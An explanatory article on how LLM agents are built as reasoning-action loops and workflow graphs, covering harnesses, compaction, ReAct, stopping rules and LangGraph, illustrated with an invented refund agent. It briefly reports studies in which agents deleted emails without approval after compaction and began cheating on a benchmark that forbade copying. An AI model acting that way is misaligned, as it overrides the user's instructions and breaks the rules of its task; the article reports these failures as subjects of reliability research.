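# LLM agents as workflow graphs and reasoning-action loops: structure, failure diagnosis and verification

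## What an agent run consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates text. An LLM agent is a system around such a model in which some of the generated text triggers actions, such as a database lookup, a payment, a change to a file or another call to a model. Companies use agents to write software and answer customers, for example. In one common design, a programmer sets the order of the actions in advance. In another, the model's output at each point determines what happens next. Agents of either design can end with a wrong result. Developers mainly deal with this by searching the log of a failed run to find where it went wrong, or by writing the required behaviour as rules that a program checks before or during a run.

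Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) acknowledges that many of the terms it covers have no universally accepted definition yet. One of its writers prompted it by asking, after a machine-learning conference, why everyone explained "harness" and "scaffold" differently.

### Model calls and tool calls

A model call is one request to the model and the response to it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software translates the input text (the prompt) into tokens, integers that represent entries in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens incrementally, and software translates them back into text. As Hugging Face points out, the model keeps no memory between calls. Anything that should influence a response, including earlier messages, must therefore be in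 that call's input.

A hypothetical online shop has a refund agent with three tools, which are functions in the shop's software: `find_order` looks up an order, `read_policy` returns the refund policy, and `issue_refund` pays money back. The agent can also send a proposed refund to a second model for review. The agent's own model can only output a tool call, a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. Other code then has to act on the request, because "The model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*).

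For the model to produce such a request, its input must describe the tool. A definition in the format of Anthropic's *Define tools* has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies the arguments and the type of each. For `issue_refund` it might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back to the customer for an order.
                  Use only for items the customer has returned.",
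  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a strict mode that makes a model's calls follow the schema reliably rather than on a best-effort basis. This guarantees the form of a call but not that its values are right, so amounts of 60 and 140 both pass because both are numbers. The guide also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already has. In its refund example, if the order number is known, code should supply it and the function should have no parameter for it. In the invented shop, that would leave the model with only the amount to fill in.

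The model receives a tool's definition and later its result, but not its code. If `issue_refund` had a bug that rounded amounts up, the model could detect it only from the description and the returned text. Some tools, most commonly web search, run on the model provider's servers instead of in the developer's program, which receives a record of what ran.

### The harness, the context window and state

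The harness is the program around the model. It builds the input for each call, executes the tool calls, adds the results to the next input, ends the run and keeps the log. Some writers call the instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold" and keep "harness" for the part that executes, while others use the two words interchangeably.

A test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example of how closely the two can depend on each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its input limit, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have this habit in the same harness, which made the resets useless. When an agent misbehaves, the cause may therefore lie in the model, in the harness,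 or in a mismatch that arose when one of them changed.

This limit is the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one model call, counting input and output together. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be roughly 2,500 pages. A long run can still fill the window, because the input grows with every message and tool result, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user.

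Harnesses commonly respond with compaction, which replaces the earlier messages with a shorter version, often a summary. Each compaction loses some detail. *A harness for every task* (Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, Anthropic, 2026) lists "don't do X" prohibitions among the details that can be lost. "Refund only returned items" is roughly that kind of rule, and a model can't be expected to apply it once it is no longer in the input.

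State is the stored data that carries over from one step of a run to the next. Part of it is the conversation so far, and part may be stored in the harness. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, documents a way for tools to read harness data directly, without the model having to generate it as an argument. The rest is in external systems, which for the shop are its order and payment records.

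The final state of the environment is what counts when judging a run. Anthropic calls this state the "outcome" and distinguishes it from what the agent reports. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### The trace

A step is one recorded model output or one tool execution. A trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the ordered log of a run's steps, with whatever inputs and outputs the harness recorded. Anthropic's definition includes the model's reasoning and all intermediate results, but how much of this a log contains depends on who built the harness.

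A trace can contain more than the model received. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers, an append-only log stored outside the harness records every model call, tool call and result. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that a user can reconstruct a whole run from this log. The harness, however, may trim or summarise what it passes to the model. The log therefore shows what happened in a run, but explaining why the model produced a particular output requires the exact input to that call, which may have been much shorter.

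### Workflows, agents and the range between them

In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang divided "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. Workflows are "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined ...", while agents are "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Simon Willison, in a post of the same title, praised them for defining "agent", since most people who use the word seem to assume that everyone shares their meaning. LangChain's documentation still makes nearly the same distinction. People also commonly use "agent" for both kinds of system, so "agent loop" is a clearer name for the second. In an agent loop, the harness calls the model, executes its tool calls, adds the results to the input and calls the model again, until the model stops making tool calls.

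The shop could build its refund agent as a workflow or as an agent loop. The workflow would be a script that looks up the order, fetches the policy, calls the model once to work out the amount, sends any amount above a set limit to the reviewer, and pays. The model could not skip the reviewer, because that branch is in the code. In an agent loop, the model would receive the tools and some instructions, and its outputs would determine which tool runs first, whether `read_policy` runs at all, and when the run ends.

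Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters most, and agent loops for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. They warn that loops cost more and that errors in them can compound, and they mention a cap on the number of iterations as a common precaution. They do not make clear which design suits refunds. They use refund requests as an example for a workflow that sorts customer queries into separate processes, but also mention refunds in an appendix on customer support, which they call a natural fit for more open-ended agents.

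The essay's categories also overlap. In one of its workflow patterns, a central model breaks up a task and hands the pieces to other models. The pieces depend on the input, so the model decides part of the path. It seems better to treat the two definitions as the ends of a range. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework describes such a range, from a single model that has tools and picks every step to a pipeline of ordinary code with no model. Microsoft says most applications fall in between, but gives no count.

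Mixtures arise in two ways:

- **A loop inside a graph.** Programmers often write a workflow as a graph, with nodes for the pieces of work and edges for the allowed moves between them. One node may contain a full agent loop. The shop could let a loop investigate a confusing order for as many steps as it needs, and leave the payment to fixed code.
- **A workflow inside a loop.** A developer can wrap a workflow so that it looks like a tool. A general support agent could then call "process refund" as it would call any function, and a fixed sequence would run behind that name.

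The choice of who decides can thus differ from one step to the next, and at some steps the answer may be a person.

Since 2026 there has been another variant, which the 2024 definitions did not cover. In dynamic workflows, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the model writes a script for the task and a separate program executes it. Anthropic says this differs from an ordinary loop in "who holds the plan", because the branching and intermediate results are kept in the script, outside the model's context. The path is in code, as in a workflow, but the code is written only after the user makes a request. The user can read the script before approving the run, but a developer cannot check every possible path before the request is made.

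### A refund that goes wrong

A run fails when it leaves the environment in a state that the task does not allow, or breaks a rule along the way. An invariant is a property that must hold at every point of every run. For the shop, one possible invariant is that the total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid for it.

Here is one run of the refund agent, invented like the shop itself. A customer bought item A for $80 and item B for $60, and has sent back B. The shop's policy has two rules. It refunds only returned items, and any refund above $100 needs approval from the reviewing model, whose job is to check the amount. The trace, with each tool request folded into the line for its execution, reads as follows:

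1. `find_order` returns both prices and the order total, $140.
2. `read_policy` returns the two rules.
3. The model writes that $140 is due.
4. The reviewing model approves $140.
5. `issue_refund` pays $140.
6. The model's final message reports that the refund succeeded.

The customer was due $60. A refund of that size would not have needed a reviewer.

Either an agent loop or a workflow could have produced these six steps. No tool returned an error, and the payment request matched its schema. Anthropic's guide to evaluations includes a sample test for a refund agent, and this run would pass the test's check that the refund has the status "processed". The $140 refund would fail another check, which caps refunds at $100, but the shop cannot copy that cap unchanged because its policy allows larger refunds with approval. The run also satisfies the candidate invariant that refunds never exceed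 the payment, since the customer paid $140 for the order and got $140 back.

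## The reasoning-action loop

### ReAct

ReAct, named for "reasoning" and "acting", is an early version of the agent loop. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *ReAct*, when researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. A ReAct run repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes a thought in ordinary text and then an action, such as a search command. The harness executes the action and appends the result as the observation. For the refund agent, the thought might be "I need the price of the returned item", the action a call to `find_order`, and the observation the two prices. A thought only adds text to the model's input for later calls to use, such as a plan or a note of what is still missing.

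The original experiments used PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few hand-written example runs in the prompt. The comparison prompts used the same examples with parts removed. Two of the tests were HotpotQA, where questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and Fever, where the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. When the prompt included actions, the model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer.

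| Prompt | Thoughts | Actions | HotpotQA (% exact match) | Fever (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | no | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | yes | no | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act | no | yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | yes | yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on both tests, but on HotpotQA the model did slightly better with no access to Wikipedia. To see why, Yao and colleagues labelled 200 of the HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. But reasoning errors, including runs that kept repeating the same thought and action, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1, came from running ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps,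 taking a majority vote among 21 reasoning-only answers.

The gains were larger where the model had to act many times. In ALFWorld, a household text game, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games and the best action-only prompt solved 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time and action-only prompting 30.1%, while human experts reached 59.6%.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on tasks such as ALFWorld, these gains came from how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even small changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected performance. The 2022 results are therefore fairly weak evidence that written thoughts improve a loop, but current agents still have the same basic structure.

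### The loop in Codex

Codex sends OpenAI's server instructions, tool definitions and a list of input items. As Bolin describes it, the list for a new conversation starts with a message about the shell tool's file and network permissions. Any instructions from the developer's settings and the user's own files come next, followed by a message that names the working directory and then the user's request. The server puts a system message, the tool definitions and the instructions before this list to form the prompt.

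Suppose the model outputs some reasoning and a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints a file. Codex runs the command and appends the reasoning, the tool call and the tool's output to the list. The output carries the same ID as the call. These three items correspond to ReAct's thought, action and observation. Codex then sends the whole list to the model again.

In Bolin's terms, a turn runs from the user's request to the message that ends the loop, so it may contain many model calls. If that message is a question and the user answers it, Codex appends the answer to the same list and begins a new turn.

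In simplified form:

```python
def run_turn(instructions, tools, items, user_message):
    items.append(user_message)
    for _ in range(MAX_CALLS):
        if count_tokens(items) > COMPACT_LIMIT:
            items = compact(items)            # shorter replacement list
        output = call_model(instructions, tools, items)
        items.extend(output)                  # reasoning, calls, messages
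        tool_calls = [x for x in output if x.type == "function_call"]
        if not tool_calls:
            return output                     # message to the user
        for call in tool_calls:
            result = execute(call.name, call.arguments)
            items.append(tool_output(call.id, result))
    return "stopped: call limit reached"
```

This code adds a call limit, which Bolin's post does not mention. It does not check whether the task is finished. In the invented refund run, the harness would return normally after step 6 because the model's last output contained a message and no tool call.

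### What a long run costs

Where possible, Codex leaves the items already in the list unchanged. If the user switches to another directory, for example, Codex appends a message about the change and keeps the earlier message. The new prompt then begins with the entire old prompt, so the provider can reuse the computation it stored for the old prompt, which is called prompt caching.

A small difference near the start of the prompt is enough to lose the benefit of caching. Tool definitions come near the start, and an early version of Codex caused cache misses by listing tools from external servers in an inconsistent order. Switching models partway through a conversation also causes a cache miss.

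The savings can be large because a loop sends the same text so many times. Let p be the number of tokens in the first prompt and d the number that each pass through the loop adds. Call number k sends p + (k − 1)d tokens, so n calls together send

np + d(0 + 1 + … + (n − 1)) = np + dn(n − 1)/2.

With a first prompt of p = 10,000 tokens, d = 2,000 tokens added between calls and n = 50 calls, the total input is 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million tokens. Only 108,000 of these are new, made up of the first prompt and 49 additions of 2,000. Doubling the number of calls to 100 would nearly quadruple the total to 10.9 million, while the new tokens would only rise to 208,000.

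*Silent and Costly* (2026) puts the price of cached input at roughly one-tenth of the standard rate. If every prefix in the 50-call example came from the cache, the input would cost about as much as 392,000 uncached tokens, or 13% of the price without caching. This estimate excludes the model's output and any charge for writing to the cache.

Measured savings are usually lower. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested web-research agents with 10,000-token system prompts on four models. With the best caching strategy for each, costs fell by 80% for GPT-5.2, 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The baseline prompt began with a unique identifier, which has the same effect as a timestamp in that position. Caching the conversation history as well as the system prompt saved little more, and with GPT-4o it delayed the first token of the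 response. But the system prompt made up most of the input in these runs. In the 50-call example, the history accounts for 83% of the input, so caching it should matter much more.

### Compaction

Longer runs still need compaction because caching does not shorten the prompt, and the last prompt in the example is 108,000 tokens long. At first, Codex users had to request compaction, and Codex would ask the model for a summary and use it as the new input. Codex now compacts automatically above a set number of tokens, using a function on OpenAI's server that returns a shorter list of items. One of these items is encrypted, so a developer cannot read it to check which details were kept.

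Compaction seems to do little harm to an agent's progress if the agent keeps its work in files. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) triggered compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on long coding and research tasks. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, did worse on one benchmark when compaction came early.

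Rules were more easily lost. In one of the benchmarks, the agent had to rebuild a program without copying it, going online, or deriving its version from the original. These three rules appeared only in the user's first message. On average, about one was missing from the first summary and nearly two from the tenth, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per compaction and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Losing the rules can't explain why some agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

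In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that compaction had a more direct effect on behaviour. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, so an agent can break a rule even when it is in the input. They also built an extractor that stores constraints separately and appends them to the summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints, compared with 17% under ordinary compaction.

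This problem could affect the refund agent because it gets its policy from the output of `read_policy`, which is in the part of the input that compaction replaces. The shop could put the policy in the instructions, which Codex sends separately, or have the harness fetch it again after each compaction. It could also store the full history and let the agent search it, as *You don't need long context* (2026) suggests. Salle and colleagues tried saving the history to a file, but scores did not improve.

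### Errors that carry forward

A mistake in a loop becomes part of the input to every later call. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents, 1,184 of which had failed. Human annotators, working from a model's drafts, marked the error that determined each failure. The median failed run had 27 steps. The median position of the determining error was step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16.

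In one of these runs, a command to enter a project's directory failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place, and nothing revealed the mistake until step 23, when a command reported that it was running outside the project. In many other failures, the agent had the information it needed. Zhao and colleagues traced 58% of the determining errors to information that the agent ignored, forgot or misread, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or ability.

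*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for multi-agent systems, though a language model did the labelling. In 72% of 95 failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The refund run fits this pattern because the $60 price of item B was in the input from step 1, before the model wrote that $140 was due.

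Earlier errors can also make new ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers from a table, and planted wrong answers in the conversation history. The more wrong answers the history contained, the lower the accuracy at turn 100, and larger models showed this effect too. Versions of the Qwen3 model that reason before answering did not, so the problem may be smaller for current agents, which mostly use reasoning models.

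The loop often continues after a run has gone wrong. Of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, only 18% ended soon after the last point where recovery still seemed possible. In 15%, the agent mainly repeated the same approach. In 24%, it kept trying to fix the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

Runs can also end too soon. If the refund model wrote "I will now issue the refund" but left out the tool call, the harness would treat the sentence as the final message and end the run without issuing the refund. For one of their benchmarks, Salle and colleagues used a harness that responds to a message without a tool call by telling the agent to take the next step, because agents tended to stop early. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) calls the opposite fault a "termination miss", in which the agent continues to reason or call tools after giving its final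 answer.

### The compounding-error estimate

According to a common back-of-the-envelope argument, long runs must fail because small errors multiply. If each step succeeds with probability q, then t steps all succeed with probability q^t. For q = 0.99 and t = 50, this is about 0.61. The probability falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(0.99) ≈ 69 steps. Raising q only slightly, to 0.999, would raise the 50-step probability to 0.95.

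Sinha and colleagues use the formula as an illustration and state that it assumes each step has the same accuracy regardless of the others, and that a single error makes the task fail.

Agents do recover from errors, however. Of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% contained at least one error, and the formula would have counted all of these as failures. If an agent repaired half of its errors, its predicted chance of success would rise from 0.61 to 0.995^50, or 0.78. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. These figures suggest that one unrepaired error can matter more than several repaired ones, but they don't prove that recovery caused the difference, since easier tasks may make both recovery and success more likely.

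Errors also cluster. If 1% of the steps in 100 runs of 50 steps are wrong, there are 50 errors. If those errors were independent, about 61 runs would have none. If they came in groups of ten, each within a single run, 95 runs would have none, although the average accuracy per step would be the same. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, cites a simulated vending business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. The survey treats independent errors as a useful null model for comparing results, not as an established law.

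A related dispute concerns how task length affects an agent's success rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task's length grew by a fixed amount, as with radioactive decay. By 2026 Ord had concluded that this risk probably declines as a task goes on.

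Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether the risk of failure declines during a task. Even if each task had its own constant risk, the average would seem to decline because the hard tasks drop out early. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, asking for either a given number of steps or twice as many. The longer version lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which were the same in both. A large part of the drop seems to have come from longer lists in the prompt. Whatever the cause, one can't predict success on a long task simply by measuring a step's accuracy in a short task and raising it to the power of the number of steps.

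### Budgets and stopping rules

Most harnesses normally let the model decide when to stop. Of the 17 agent frameworks surveyed in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), those from OpenAI and Anthropic stop when the output contains no tool call, as Codex does. Others, such as Hugging Face's smolagents, give the model a tool for submitting its final answer. A message that only announces the next action then can't be mistaken for a final answer, but the model may still call the tool too early.

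Frameworks also offer hard limits as a backstop. The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns, and LangChain warns that turning off its iteration limit may cause infinite loops, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes. Yao and colleagues capped runs at seven steps for HotpotQA and five for Fever because more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of the HotpotQA runs with correct answers took seven steps.

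Limits can noticeably lower the success rate where run lengths vary more. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), capping a coding agent's runs at the 75th percentile of their normal length saved 13–21% of the cost but lowered the success rate by 8–16 percentage points. Submitting the unfinished patch at the cap, instead of discarding the run, reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points. If there is a check for the patch to pass, the run can instead stop as soon as a patch first passes it. This saved 26–31% of the cost and lowered the success rate by at most 3 points, or 3.9 in a later test on new tasks.

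Stating the budget in the prompt can also lead agents to use it up on searches they have already judged useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents searched a source that kept failing. Doubling the stated budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth and about doubled their tool calls, with no gain in success.

A harness can also detect repetition directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes storing a short fingerprint of each recent action and its result. When a fingerprint recurs, the harness can add a hint, block the action for one step, return to an earlier checkpoint or ask the user for help. Hints work only some of the time. In *Wink* (2026), a study of automatic course correction for coding agents, infinite loops were the most common problem that agents recovered from, but in 37% of the unsuccessful cases the agent ignored the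 correction.

Any forced stop also leaves the environment as it was at that moment. If the refund run reached its limit just after step 5, the shop would have paid the $140 but not messaged the customer. A harness that then restarted the run from the beginning could pay a second time.

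## Workflow graphs

Where an agent loop leaves the order of the calls to the model, a workflow graph sets out the possible orders beforehand.

### Nodes, edges and state

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, define a workflow graph in a way that fits several agent frameworks. It is a tuple G = (V, E, κ_V, κ_E, T, v₀, V_f), where:

- V is a finite set of nodes, and E ⊆ V × V is a set of directed edges between them.
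- κ_V gives each node one of eight kinds: entry, exit, model call, tool, router, human, subgraph (a whole graph inside one node) or pass-through.
- κ_E gives each edge one of four kinds: direct, conditional, parallel or loop.
- T gives each tool node the names of the tools it may call. For all other nodes this set is empty.
- v₀ is the single entry node, and V_f is the set of exit nodes.

These parts describe only where a run may go, but the nodes also need data. LangChain's *Graph API* explains that nodes in LangGraph share a state, a set of named values that they read and update. To add this to the definition, let each name k have a current value s_k and a merge function ρ_k, which LangGraph calls a reducer. When a node returns a value u for k, the runtime replaces s_k with ρ_k(s_k, u). By default ρ_k(s_k, u) = u, so the returned value overwrites the old one. For a list, a developer can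 choose a reducer that appends instead.

The invented shop's refund workflow could look like this, with a staff member who decides whenever the reviewing model rejects an amount:

```
start
  |
find_order  (tool)
  |
read_policy  (tool)
  |
set_amount  (model call)
  |
check_limit  (router) ---- $100 or less ----+
  |                                         |
  | above $100                              |
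  |                                         v
review  (model call) ------ approved ----> issue_refund  (tool)
  |                                         ^     |
  | rejected                                |     |
  |                                         |     |
ask_staff  (human) -------- approved -------+     |
  |                                               |
  | rejected                                      |
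  |                                               |
write_reply  (model call) <-----------------------+
  |
end
```

The graph has 10 nodes and 12 edges. Six edges are conditional, two each from `check_limit`, `review` and `ask_staff`. Four paths lead from start to end, and the failed $140 run would have followed one of them, through `review` and `issue_refund`. The edges could not have prevented the error, because the model sets the amount inside a node.

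### How a runtime executes the graph

In LangGraph, the middle of this workflow would look roughly like this:

```python
class RefundState(TypedDict):
    order: dict
    policy: str
    amount: float
    approved: bool
    notes: Annotated[list, operator.add]     # reducer: append

def check_limit(state):
    return "review" if state["amount"] > 100 else "issue_refund"

builder = StateGraph(RefundState)
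builder.add_node("set_amount", set_amount)   # likewise for the others
builder.add_edge("read_policy", "set_amount")
builder.add_conditional_edges("set_amount", check_limit)
graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=checkpointer)
```

The router here is a function, `check_limit`, without a node of its own. LangGraph calls it with the current state after `set_amount` runs, and the name it returns determines the next node. A routing function can also return several names, and those nodes then run in parallel.

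A branch like this is only as reliable as the value it reads. If the model had made the opposite mistake and stored $95 when $140 was due, the run would have skipped the reviewer.

A leftover edge can also make a step run too early. If a developer adds the conditional edge but forgets to delete an old fixed edge from `set_amount` to `issue_refund`, LangGraph can follow both, and the shop would pay the refund while the reviewing model was still checking it. LangChain advises using either fixed or conditional edges from a given node, not both.

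The runtime executes the graph in rounds called super-steps. According to LangChain, in each round it selects the nodes that have received input, runs them in parallel, and then applies their updates to the state. A node therefore cannot read what another node writes in the same super-step. The run ends when no node has input waiting. LangChain named this runtime Pregel, after a Google algorithm for large parallel computations on graphs.

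Neither `find_order` nor `read_policy` uses the other's result, so the shop could save time by adding an edge from `start` to each. Both would run in one super-step and `set_amount` in the next. This works because the two branches are equally long. If the policy branch had a second node, the order branch would trigger `set_amount` before the policy had arrived, unless the developer made `set_amount` wait for both branches.

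Parallel nodes may also write to the same name. If the shop runs two reviewing models at once and each stores its verdict under `approved`, the default reducer would have to overwrite one verdict with the other, and nothing determines which one survives. LangGraph stops with an error instead, as LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains. An appending reducer would keep both verdicts in a list, and the routing function could then require two approvals.

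When the runtime appends each update to the list of verdicts, a node can't clear the old ones by returning an empty list, because appending an empty list changes nothing. If the model then proposed a new amount, the approvals of the old amount would still be in the state. LangGraph has a separate `Overwrite` instruction for replacing the list.

LangGraph also caps the number of super-steps in a run. Since version 1.1.4 the default cap has been 10,007, far more than the refund graph could use. A graph that cycles between two nodes can run about 5,000 rounds before reaching the cap, so it offers little protection against an expensive loop unless the developer lowers it.

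### Checkpoints and human approval

A checkpointer saves the state at every super-step under a thread ID. LangChain explains that after a crash, a run can continue from the last checkpoint instead of starting over. If one of several parallel nodes fails, the runtime keeps the results of the others and does not run them again.

LangGraph's checkpoint setting determines how much progress a run can lose in a crash. LangGraph can save a checkpoint before the next super-step starts, in the background while that step runs, or only when the whole run ends. If it saves only at the end, a crash midway leaves no intermediate state to resume from. Saving before the next super-step starts is the slowest option but seems the right one for a workflow that pays out money.

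Checkpoints also let a run wait for a person. The `ask_staff` node would call LangGraph's `interrupt` function with the order and the proposed amount. The runtime then saves the state and pauses the run, for days if necessary. To resume it, a program calls the graph with the same thread ID and the staff member's answer. The answer becomes the return value of `interrupt`. The node stores it in the state, where a conditional edge reads it.

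However, LangChain warns that the node runs again from its beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If `ask_staff` started by messaging the customer about the delay, the customer would get the message twice.

A payment can repeat even without a pause. If the process crashed after `issue_refund` had paid but before the runtime saved the result, a retry would pay again. A checkpointer therefore reduces the risk that a restarted run pays twice but does not remove it. LangChain recommends idempotent operations, which have the same effect however often they run. The shop could give each refund a unique key and have the payment system ignore any request whose key it has already processed.

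Long pauses cause other problems. While a refund waits for approval, a colleague might refund the same item over the phone, so LangChain advises reading outside data again before acting on an approval. The developer may also change the graph during the pause. LangGraph looks up the waiting node by name, so renaming `ask_staff` while refunds are waiting there would make those runs fail when they resume.

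Developers can also replay a run from an earlier checkpoint, with or without changing the state. Nodes before the checkpoint keep their saved results, while later nodes run again, including their model calls and requests to other systems. Replaying the failed refund from just before `set_amount` might produce $60 this time, but it would also send a real payment unless the developer had replaced `issue_refund` with a test version.

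### Other frameworks

Some frameworks leave the edges implicit, so Xavier and colleagues had to reconstruct them to apply one definition to all four frameworks they covered. In CrewAI, a developer supplies a list of tasks and chooses whether they run in sequence or under a manager. A task can also take other tasks' output as context. AutoGen arranges agents in a group chat, where the possible order of speakers forms the graph and a fixed rotation creates a loop. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), developers nest agents inside sequential, parallel and loop agents, which produces a tree.

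Google and Microsoft have since moved towards explicit graphs. Google's *Build graph routes for agent workflows* documents a `Workflow` object in ADK 2.0 that takes a list of edges between functions, agents, tools and human input. Microsoft calls its Agent Framework the direct successor to two of its other frameworks, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. Agent Framework has "executors" in place of nodes, and Microsoft says it also runs in supersteps.

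Google's *Why we built ADK 2.0* gives an example similar to the refund agent. A model compares a complaint with company policy and must answer with exactly "true" or "false". A short function then chooses the route by testing whether the answer contains the string "true". If the model instead answered "It is not true that this customer qualifies", the function would send the complaint down the route for eligible customers. Testing for an exact match would prevent this.

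### Five common patterns

Anthropic's 2024 essay named five workflow patterns, and LangChain's *Workflows and agents* gives code for each of them.

| Pattern | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | A task with fixed subtasks | The result of the last subtask |
| Routing | A request of one of several known types | The result of the branch for that type |
| Parallel calls | Independent subtasks, or one task to repeat | A combined result or a vote |
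| Orchestrator and workers | A task whose subtasks depend on the input | A synthesis of the workers' results |
| Evaluator and optimiser | A task with clear criteria for success | A draft that the evaluator has accepted |

In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the one before, so an early error affects everything after it. Developers can put a check in ordinary code between two calls, but the check may itself be wrong. LangChain's example page has two versions of a program that generates a joke and looks for a question mark or exclamation mark as a rough sign of a punchline. A joke with such a mark passes the check in one version and fails it in the other, and neither version would report an error.

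A routing workflow classifies the input and sends it to a branch with its own prompt and tools. It can also save money by sending easy questions to a smaller model. The typical fault is a wrong classification, which the chosen branch may be unable to correct. For example, the workflow might send the message "I sent back the lamp, when does the new one arrive?" to the refund branch, although the customer wants an exchange. Anthropic recommends routing only where the classification can be accurate.

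Parallel calls either divide the work or repeat it. One model can answer a user while another screens the request for inappropriate content, or several calls can look for security flaws in the same code. Problems tend to arise when the results disagree. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises deciding how to combine them, such as by majority vote or by deferring to the most specialised agent, before building the workflow. Voting helps less when the calls share a source of error. For example, three reviewing models that received only the order total of $140 could easily all approve the wrong refund.

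The orchestrator-workers pattern suits tasks such as a code change that affects an unknown number of files. One model splits up the task, and LangGraph's `Send` starts the same worker node once for each piece, with separate input each time. In LangChain's example, the orchestrator plans a report, each worker writes a section from its title and description, and a final node joins the sections without checking them. If the plan omits a topic or covers it twice, no worker can detect the error because none receives the whole plan.

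In an evaluator-optimiser workflow, one model writes a draft and another judges it, and the process repeats until the draft passes. Anthropic warns of expensive loops in which the evaluator keeps finding minor issues after the quality has stopped improving, and recommends a maximum number of rounds. LangChain's example, which writes jokes, has no maximum. After a rejection, its generator also receives the evaluator's feedback without the rejected joke, so it has to start afresh instead of revising.

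The refund graph is a chain with a routing step. Its reviewer only accepts or rejects, and a rejection goes to a staff member. If an edge led from `review` back to `set_amount` and the state carried the reviewer's objections, `review` would act as an evaluator and `set_amount` as an optimiser.

Anthropic's 2026 guide reports that chains, parallel calls and evaluator-optimiser loops cover the vast majority of production uses. The claim is based on work with dozens of teams, and the guide gives no figures on how much any pattern improves results. It recommends first trying a single agent with the steps written into its prompt, and building a workflow only if that proves unreliable.

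### An agent loop as a graph

An agent loop is also a workflow graph. In LangChain's version, one node calls the model and another executes tool calls. A conditional edge leads from the model node to the tool node if the last message contains a tool call, and to the end if it doesn't. A fixed edge leads from the tool node back to the model. LangChain's *create_agent* function builds such a graph.

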